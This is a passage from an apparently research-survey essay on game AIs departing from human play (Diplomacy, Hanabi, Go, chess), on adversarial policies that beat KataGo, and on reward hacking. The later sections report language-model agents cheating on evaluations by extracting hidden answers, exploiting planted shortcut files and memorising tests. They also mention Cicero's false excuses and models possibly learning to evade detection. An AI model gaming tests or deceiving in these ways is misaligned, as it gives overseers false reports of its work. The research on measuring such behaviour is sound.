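1. A network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players.
2. The program simulates many rounds of the turn. In each round, every player draws a value of k at random, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and chooses an action by a version of the formula above.
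3. Over the rounds, each player's choices adapt to how well the actions have done against the others.
4. Diplodocus plays its own action with k = 0.0001. On the first turn it uses 0.01, so that its openings are more varied and more like those of people.

The range of penalties lets the program account for both players who follow convention closely and players who calculate more. Its own penalty is low because the other players don't know that it is less tied to convention than they are.

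Bakhtin and colleagues compared several agents in a pool of other programs, then entered four of them in a tournament with people. Sixty-two people took part in the 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion. The ranks below are for the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

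| Agent | Tie to human play | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty during training | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty during training | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | No penalty on its own actions during training, but assumed that others copy people | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores among people have standard errors of three to four points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The comparison among programs is more precise but favours Diplodocus, because five of the eight programs in the pool used the same search method. DORA's result is harder to explain as chance, because it scored about half as much among people as either version of Diplodocus and had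 also scored below the 14.3% average against six SearchBots.

Nothing in BRBot's training limited how far it could move from human play. It learned the best reply to players who behave exactly as the imitation model predicts. One of three experts who later reviewed the games called it very non-human, yet it finished sixth. An agent can therefore do well with unusual moves if it predicts well how people will respond to them.

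### Agreement that falls during training

The clearest case of drift over a full training run also comes from Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often each agent's network predicted the human order in about 630 games held out of training. DORA and an agent that began training on human games but had no penalty both moved away from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while its predictions stayed accurate.

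How one measures strength matters here. The researchers tested the agents against six copies of a program that plays like people, and the agents without a penalty did far worse than Diplodocus-High. The same agents might look much stronger against their own earlier versions. Moving away from human play therefore did not bring them better results against human-style opponents. Their training rewarded success among copies of themselves, and they developed habits that suited those copies.

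### What experts noticed

Three Diplomacy experts each reviewed 28 tournament games, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent had played in each. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human and the one they would most like as a partner.

One expert wrote that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, and it didn't allow for players who take revenge even when revenge is not their best move. Another expert complained that it attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't account for this turning them against it. We would expect these mistakes from a system trained only against copies of itself.

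The experts disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which finished third in the tournament. One called it exceptional, and another said that some of its moves were not what you would expect from a person but were stronger than a person's. The last called it "very weak" and thought it abandoned its own position for questionable adventures.

Markus Zijlstra, the expert whose account of Diplodocus's naval opening Dharna and colleagues collected, also once saw it abandon its entire homeland as England. It could no longer build units, but it later recaptured the territory and finished in an extremely strong position. In another game, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, then gave his units support they didn't need, as if to offer an alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, it attacked him at once. A penalty for departing from human play did not prevent these plans.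 Many of the individual moves could be quite ordinary, even if people rarely combine them in this way.

Zijlstra adopted part of the idea. When under attack, he now pushes toward easily defended areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of prioritizing his home centres.

### Cicero and human conversation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. Meta's program Cicero (2022) combines a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with strategic planning, and its developers trained it on human games and conversations. It needed the conversations because a program that developed its own language through self-play could not negotiate with people.

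*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them and on average ended with more supply centres than the people did. But it held three to five of the seven seats in each game, so it would have won 43% to 71% of games if every seat were equally likely to win. Its 83% win rate is above that range, but less impressive than it first looks. The supply-centre comparison is fairer because it matched people and Cicero by the power they played.

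Although Cicero was trained on human data, the players knew that a computer was taking part and could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites an analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication.

Zijlstra gives one example of how ordinary human behaviour can add up to an unusual strategy. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it rarely lied. When it planned to betray someone, a filter rejected its honest messages because sending them would hurt its position, so it stayed silent. On the next turn, it often apologized and claimed not to have seen the other player's message in time. People make the same excuse, which is probably why Cicero learned it. Other players often believed it and kept cooperating.

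### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative game in which two to five players try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can't see their own cards and must rely on a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so a hint can carry more than its literal meaning. One group might use a hint about a single card to mean "play this now", while another might use it to mean "don't throw this away". Either convention works if everyone shares it, but a player who mixes them up may play the wrong card and lose the team a life.

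Programs trained by self-play can settle on any consistent convention, but people use only a few of the possible ones. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even unlimited training would not fix this mismatch, and cite experiments in which Hanabi programs trained only by self-play did badly with people or human-like partners. Other researchers have tried to train compatible partners without human data, with some success in simplified settings.

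Jacob and colleagues tested their penalty in two-player Hanabi, starting from an imitation model trained on about 236,000 human games. The values of k are larger here because Q is measured in Hanabi points. In the table, both partners use the formula to choose moves.

| k | Human moves predicted | Average team score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, no search | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 10 | About 64% | 15.2 |
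| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.2 |

At k = 10, the pair scored much higher with no loss of accuracy in predicting human moves, mainly because search removed blunders that the imitation model had copied from people or made by sampling unlikely moves. A weaker penalty raised the score further but reduced agreement with people somewhat. With no penalty, the pair lost most of its agreement with people and scored lower than at k = 0.5.

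A second comparison helps explain the lower score. Each searching player assumes that its partner plays like the imitation model. In a version where every player always chose its highest-rated move, without a penalty, a pair with one searching player scored 22.8, but a pair with two scored only 20.0 because each departed from the play that the other expected. With k = 0.5, the second searching player raised the score from 23.1 to 23.7.

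Some of the loss could instead come from the neural network that the program uses to guess its hidden cards. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the network guesses less accurately when play becomes unlike the games they trained it on. The tests paired programs only with each other, so they don't show how much human partners would gain from the penalty.

### A different use of human play in StarCraft

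AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, reached grandmaster level, the highest league for human players, in 2019. It began with networks trained on human games, and its self-play training included a penalty for departing from them. Its developers included the penalty "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", as quoted by Jacob and colleagues. AlphaStar played matches between two opponents, so it had no partner whose conventions it needed to share.

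Exploration is difficult in games with a huge number of possible actions, because almost all of them are useless. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible actions on a single turn. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) show a position in which France is doing well unless Austria finds one of two actions, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. Human games help a program focus its exploration on the small set of actions that contains the sensible ones.

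DORA's success in two-player Diplomacy shows that better exploration can replace this kind of help. During training, DORA took actions that already looked good and tried changing the orders of units close together on the map. This added about 100 Elo over training without it, while trying completely random actions added only about 30. But exploration can't replace knowledge of human conventions, because the rules of Diplomacy and Hanabi don't determine which conventions people will use.

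### When leaving human play pays

These experiments suggest that drifting from human play helps a system when a move's value doesn't depend on other players sharing the human convention it breaks. Two-player Diplomacy, chess and Go meet this condition. In these games, an opponent who fails to understand a strong move only makes it more effective.

Whether a system needs to stay close to human play depends on how much the game requires cooperation, not on the number of players. Pluribus trained without human games and still beat professionals at six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. In seven-player Diplomacy and in Hanabi, a player needs others to recognize a signal or match a plan, so a system that moves away from human play loses the cooperation of human players.

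How much a system loses by departing from human play also depends on who else is playing. When the human-style SearchBot played against six copies of DORA, it didn't share their conventions and scored 1.1%. If most players were copies of one self-play system, people would have to learn its conventions or lose.

A system can still gain by breaking a convention if it predicts how other players will react, as BRBot's results suggest. But those reactions can change, and if people playing France learned to attack Germany after Diplodocus's naval opening, that opening could become a bad one even though the rules and the program stayed the same.

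## Whether unusual moves are good moves

In chess, Go and checkers, unlike Diplomacy, every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. A move is a mistake if it worsens that result for the player, for example by turning a win into a draw. An engine's unusual move is better than the usual human move if only the human move is a mistake, and the two are equally good if neither is.

Nobody knows the perfect result of most positions in full-size chess or Go, so researchers usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

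| Unusual move | Test in a solved position | Evidence in an unsolved position |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the usual move | It keeps the result and the usual move doesn't | It stays ahead in deeper searches and with other engines, and wins more games from there |
| Equal to it | Both keep the result | The estimates are close, and games from the two positions end about equally well |
| Mistake | It worsens the result | A deeper search lowers its estimate, or an opponent finds a way to punish it |

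An engine's preference for its own move doesn't by itself show that the move is better. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) point out in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* that an engine may rate one move above another even when both lead to the same result.

The size of the gap in value between two moves is more informative. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measures it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. He assumes that a player picks the better of two moves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/d)), where d is about 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. With a gap of 20 centipawns, an expert would pick the better move 88% of the time, while a beginner would pick it 55% of the time, which is close to choosing at random.

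Small advantages are common in strong play. Barthelemy ran Stockfish on about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, and in about 64% of them neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn. Many of these positions are probably draws with perfect play, and often several moves would keep the draw.

An engine's best move can also be a worse choice for a person, who may not find the right follow-up moves. If a plan needs four precise moves and a player has a 70% chance of finding each one, the plan works only 24% of the time. A simpler move with a slightly lower evaluation may then be the better choice.

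### Perfect play in chess endgames and checkers

A tablebase lists the result, under perfect play, of every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces. To build one, a program starts from final positions, such as checkmates, and works backward until it has labelled every position. Six-piece tablebases are fairly manageable, but a seven-piece one takes up more than 100 terabytes.

Researchers used the same backward method in solving checkers, which is a draw with perfect play. The proof took hundreds of computers about a decade, and no person could check it by hand, according to *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013). Gardner's minichess, which is chess on a smaller board, is also a draw, and a person can check its much shorter proof. Solving it revealed positions that Stockfish evaluated incorrectly.

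Anderson and colleagues used six-piece tablebases to count human mistakes in 880,000 positions from games between the world's strongest tournament players and 24.6 million from amateur games on an online server. They left out positions that were already lost. The mistake rates fit well with a simple formula in which each sound move is c times as likely to be played as each mistake, where c is about 100 for the tournament players and 15 for the amateurs. If nine of ten legal moves are mistakes, the formula gives even the tournament players a mistake rate of 8%, compared with 38% for the amateurs.

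In a few common chess positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones. The players had a forced win and couldn't lose, so they had no reason to gamble. The stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, which could make a perfect move look wrong to them.

Plaat notes that the correct line in an endgame can look highly "artificial" and include counter-intuitive moves. Such endings can seem senseless even to a grandmaster, likely for two reasons. Sometimes only one move wins, and its purpose becomes clear only many moves later. People organize an endgame around plans, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, but a tablebase contains only results. At other times, many moves win, and a table that records only the result scores them all the same, so a program that follows it may shuffle a piece back and forth without making progress. The first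 kind of strange move is better than what a person would probably play, while the second is only as good.

### Strong play that is not perfect

Researchers can also use solved games to check engines. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a program can calculate the best moves exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a grid, which removes that square and everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

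Kong and colleagues call the ordinary agents strong, but their main evidence is how often the agents matched the exact solver, not how often they beat other players. They also trained a second version on both self-play and the solver's preferred moves, and had each version play 60 full games against itself.

| Game | Agent | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
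| Connect Four | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Connect Four | Solver-trained | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Solver-trained | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Solver-trained | 100% | 60 of 60 |

Every mismatch in Chomp gave away a forced win, because the percentages count only positions with a winning move. In Connect Four, some mismatches probably didn't change the result, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher. But the ordinary agent did make real mistakes there. In 14% of the positions where the player to move was losing, that player went on to win, which could happen only if the opponent gave away a won game.

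Self-play can reward moves that give away a win. If the agent's copy fails to take advantage, the bad move counts as part of a victory in the training data. This may be why the ordinary agent often went wrong on its first move in both games. The solver-trained agent wasn't perfect either. On the 10×11 Chomp board, it made no mistakes from the starting position but chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions that had one.

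These are small games, and the results come from three training runs per version. The agents' mistakes weren't compared with human play, so we can't tell how many of them people would find strange. But the results do show that a program can play well without having found the best moves, so its unusual moves may be wrong.

### Where drift has to stop

The rules of a game determine which moves keep the best result in each position, however strong the player is. Suppose professionals make a mistake in 5% of positions. A perfect player has to play a different move in those positions but could play the professionals' move in all the others. As an engine approaches perfection, the further improvement it can get by departing from human play shrinks to zero.

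A perfect player could still differ from people in most positions by always choosing the least popular of the equally good moves. But it couldn't get any stronger, so any further drift from human play would not come from greater strength.

Small-board Go may already be close to this point. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new version of KataGo's library of analysed openings on a 9×9 board. The new version has about 70% more data, but the great majority of lines that KataGo had considered draws remained stable. Its estimates for most rejected moves shifted closer to a certain win or loss. Some evaluations changed a lot, so the library does not solve the game.

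Programs still had considerable room to improve at full-size Go after 2016. The 2016 version of AlphaGo would need a three-stone head start to play evenly against today's KataGo, according to an estimate in Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). Some of AlphaGo's unusual moves may therefore have been mistakes that no person or program could recognize at the time.

### An attacker that beats KataGo

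Researchers have also found serious mistakes in superhuman Go programs by training an opponent to find them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could get the KataGo network's response to any position but couldn't see its internal settings. It started from a random network and played against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search. Training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

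Their first attacker beat KataGo without search by getting it to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, a second attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, and KataGo misjudges the ring's risk of capture. The table shows the second attacker's results against KataGo without the blocking rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
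|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often only one move before. KataGo's own evaluation therefore couldn't have identified the mistake.

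The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An Elo rating based only on games against KataGo would rank the attacker above every human player. Winning with a strange move is therefore good evidence that the move works against that particular opponent, but not that it is good in general.

People can use the same approach. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a professional lose to anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks against several strong Go programs.

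### Defences and current Go engines

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Result against a new attacker, with 65,536 visits for the defender |
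|---|---|
| Training from positions like those in the attack | Attacker won 56% against a May 2024 KataGo network |
| Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker in turn | Attacker won 42% |
| A vision transformer, a network design that can directly relate distant parts of the board | Attacker won 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. But new attackers found variations on the same weakness, all of which a person can easily defend against. Since the weakness also appeared in a program with a different network design, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself may never face an opponent that sets this kind of problem.

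Search helped more against some of the new attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that one attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. These tests don't show how vulnerable KataGo's latest networks are.

KataGo remains far ahead of people in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he started each game with two stones on the board, worth about 18.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that even with that advantage, he wasn't confident he could beat it consistently. He lost the first game after struggling with an unfamiliar approach move and later miscalculating, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The move worked against him, but his defeat doesn't prove that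 it was the best move.

Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. With two extra stones, Shin almost certainly started in a winning position. If so, Shin would have won with perfect play whatever KataGo did, so by the strict test all of KataGo's moves were equal. But some moves would have been much more likely to lead a person into a mistake. Anderson and colleagues call choosing moves for this reason speculative play. A weaker player might do this better than KataGo, because KataGo learned its evaluations from games against opponents as strong as itself.

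Unusual play can therefore come from weakness as well as strength. The attacker chooses moves that no professional would play, and KataGo sometimes loses stones that an amateur would save. Random play also creates more tension on a Go board than professionals or Leela Zero do. A measure of atypicality would give the same score to an engine that plays ten unusual moves per game, eight of them mistakes, and an engine that plays ten with no mistakes among them. To use unusual moves as evidence of capability, researchers would have to check which are better than the human choice.

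## Evidence from tasks without exact rules or scores

Outside games, people usually have to train a system on a stand-in for what they want, such as a rating or a set of tests that a program must pass. Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward, and the measure of what people actually want the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't serve the real purpose.

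Go players may learn from a strong engine that they were wrong to avoid a move. But when programmers avoid editing the tests that check their code, it is usually because editing them would defeat the tests' purpose. More capable systems might find more such shortcuts, or they might need fewer because they can do the task properly. Researchers can find out which effect is larger by comparing systems of different capability. Most studies that do this measure reward hacking, which is only one way to depart from what people would do.

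### Flawed rewards in simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each somewhat different from the true reward, then trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

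In five of the nine cases, more capable agents ended up with a lower true reward. In four of those five, the reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars before the highway. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15. If it stops and the others drive at 20, the average is 19, although one car never arrives.

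The insulin case is more debatable. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to the patient. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks used more than that. A patient who cared mainly about health might still prefer the larger networks' treatment.

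Greater capability did no harm when the proxy and the true reward required the same skills. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points, but some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. In another version, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, and longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

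Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by measuring how far an agent's behaviour was from that of a trusted agent, usually a smaller network that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One measure of distance, a relative of KL divergence, scored 89% in one traffic case but only 45% in the pandemic case. Another scored 88% in the pandemic case but 57% in one of the traffic cases. As in Go, how unusual an agent's behaviour was did not reliably show whether it was good or bad.

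### Optimizing against a model of human preferences

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly against this proxy for human preferences. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on labels from this model, then optimized a language model against each one by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

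The language models had first trained on answers written by people. Their KL divergence from this starting point therefore roughly measures how far they moved from imitating people. As it grew, the true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. For best-of-n, the true reward followed the formula

true reward = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. The table applies the formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

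| Answers drawn | KL divergence from the start | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 0.38 |

With these constants, the best choice is about 150 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

This differs from the chess and Go experiments by Jacob and colleagues, in which strength rose each time they let the system move further from human play. The value estimates there were also imperfect, but they were good enough for search to keep improving the results. Gao and colleagues think true reward falls mainly because the language model moves toward answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer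 answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimize the proxy reward more. It started out better and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and caution that the pattern might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

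They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting point, like the one that made agents stronger in Diplomacy and Hanabi. Here it worked like stopping training early, limiting the damage without raising the true reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so the weaker systems followed a crude proxy further. The effect of the amount of training data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but did not find an explicit law.

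### Cheating rates in recent language models

Many language models now work as agents that write and run code, so they have access to the tests that score their work. Benchmarks of these agents include ordinary runs as well as strange ones, whereas the collection by Dharna and colleagues includes only cases that surprised researchers.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes exploited bugs or used forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

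| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But it doubts that Sol is far ahead of other leading models in ability, so the high rate isn't clear evidence that capability causes cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

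Comparisons across many models conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, then told the models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered problems from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of altered short algorithmic problems. On the software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. However, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

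This method counts only successful cheating, so it misses attempts by weak models whose code still fails the test. Some of the increase in cheating with capability could therefore come from greater skill at cheating rather than greater willingness.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combined those features. The researchers defined reward hacking as the gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and more capable models had smaller gaps.

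But this measure counts some honest failures as hacking. A weak model that builds each part of a database correctly but can't make the parts work together gets the same kind of gap as a model that memorized the tests. One agent did memorize them, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers. The trend shows that weaker models write programs that work less well, but not necessarily that they cheat more.

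When Zhao and colleagues let the agents search longer, the gap did not disappear, and the worst cases often became worse. Longer search gave the agents more chances to improve a program, but also more chances to find one that passed the visible tests for the wrong reasons. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. For the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

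*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used AI judges and human reviewers to look for cheating on difficult programming problems. It found no significant overall trend over time, though among Anthropic's reasoning models the cheating rate fell as capability rose. But the set of problems was fixed, and models cheated less on problems they could solve, so newer models might cheat just as often on problems that are hard for them.

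*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, advises against combining these kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. Averaging the results of Zhong and colleagues with those of Zhao and colleagues might show no effect of capability, even if greater capability increased successful cheating and reduced honest mistakes.

### Games with a way around the rules

A game with exact rules can still allow reward hacking if the player can access the software that runs it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had 12 language models play text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. The researchers planted shortcuts there, including a file with the answer and a bug in the game's code, and recorded when a model used them. In some two-player games, a model could also read or edit its opponent's instructions. Language models tasked with beating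 a chess engine have also sometimes acted outside the game.

On average, the models used a shortcut in between 8.5% and 28.5% of their three-game sessions. Their win rates in games without shortcuts ranged from 39.6% to 58.3%. The two rates were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate and used shortcuts in 9.5% of sessions, while GLM-5.1 won almost as often and used them in 25.9%. A model's behaviour with one kind of shortcut also did not predict its behaviour with another.

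Difficulty had a clearer effect. Roth and colleagues made three games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most of the five models they tested used shortcuts more often. The same game is easier for a stronger model, which might therefore use fewer shortcuts on a fixed set of tasks but more when people give it harder ones.

### The effects of training and opportunity

To separate capability from other causes, researchers need models that are similar in ability but different in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file left over from the scoring system. The harder versions required more work but had the same shortcuts.

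| Model | Tasks completed | Shortcut rate, standard tasks | Shortcut rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks but took shortcuts at very different rates, so ability on these tasks can't explain the difference. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero are a closer comparison because they share a design and initial training. V3 was then trained mostly on example answers, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever earns a high score. R1-Zero took shortcuts more than 20 times as often as V3.

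This is good evidence that training matters, but the two models differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning, which is why Thaman describes the comparison as observational. The lowest rates in the table probably depend on one or two incidents each, so small differences between them mean little.

Habits learned in one kind of task can carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested small open models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On programming problems unlike their training tasks, 10% to 14% of the three highest-scoring models' solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Cheating was less common on these problems than on an easier set, which seems to contradict the effect of difficulty in the other studies. This is probably because small models struggle to carry out a cheat on a hard problem, while larger ones can cheat but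 often don't need to.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a related threshold in one environment, where models visibly exploited a flawed scoring system only once they were large enough to predict what it would accept. Three families of models became better at this kind of prediction after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. Safety training could partly prevent them from using this ability to exploit the scoring, so a model that is capable of hacking may not do it often.

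Opportunity and instructions also affect how often AI systems cheat. Thaman restricted access to files and made scoring more secure, which reduced the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in the share of tasks completed. Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating to almost zero by hiding the tests, but honest performance also fell. On one set of problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same instructions. On another set, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

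The lower rates in newer Claude models suggest that developers can train a model to exploit less as it becomes more capable. However, the released models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the decline comes from training against cheating. A better test would give this training to only some copies of one model, then compare the two groups on tasks that are equally difficult for both. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

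### When optimization makes answers more alike

Optimization can also move a system away from people by making its answers too ordinary. Readers often notice that language models' answers resemble each other more than different people's answers do. Training against a reward model can produce this effect even if the reward model has no preference for strange answers.

Suppose 40% of people answer a question with A, 30% with B, 20% with C and 10% with D, and a reward model rates the answers in the same order. A system that draws four answers from this distribution and returns the highest-rated one chooses A 87% of the time. Two random people give the same answer 30% of the time, but the system agrees with a random person 39% of the time and with another run of itself 77% of the time. By move-matching accuracy, the system matches people more often than they match each other, but by KL divergence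 it has moved away from them, because it has lost most of the variety in their answers.

The distances that Gao and colleagues measured therefore can't show whether the answers became stranger or more like one another. Both could happen if a reward model favours length, since the answers might all become unusually long. Researchers could measure the two changes separately by collecting many answers to the same question from both people and the system, then checking how rare each of the system's answers is among people and how much the system's answers vary.

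## Whether unusual moves support claims about extreme outcomes

Dharna and colleagues write that "the same optimization process drives both paradigm-shifting breakthroughs and pathological exploits", and they count move 37 among the breakthroughs. If they are right, a Go engine's discovery of a move nobody expected is some evidence that strong optimizers with imperfect goals will find harmful solutions nobody expected. That inference takes several steps, and games provide evidence for only some of them.

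### The argument in steps

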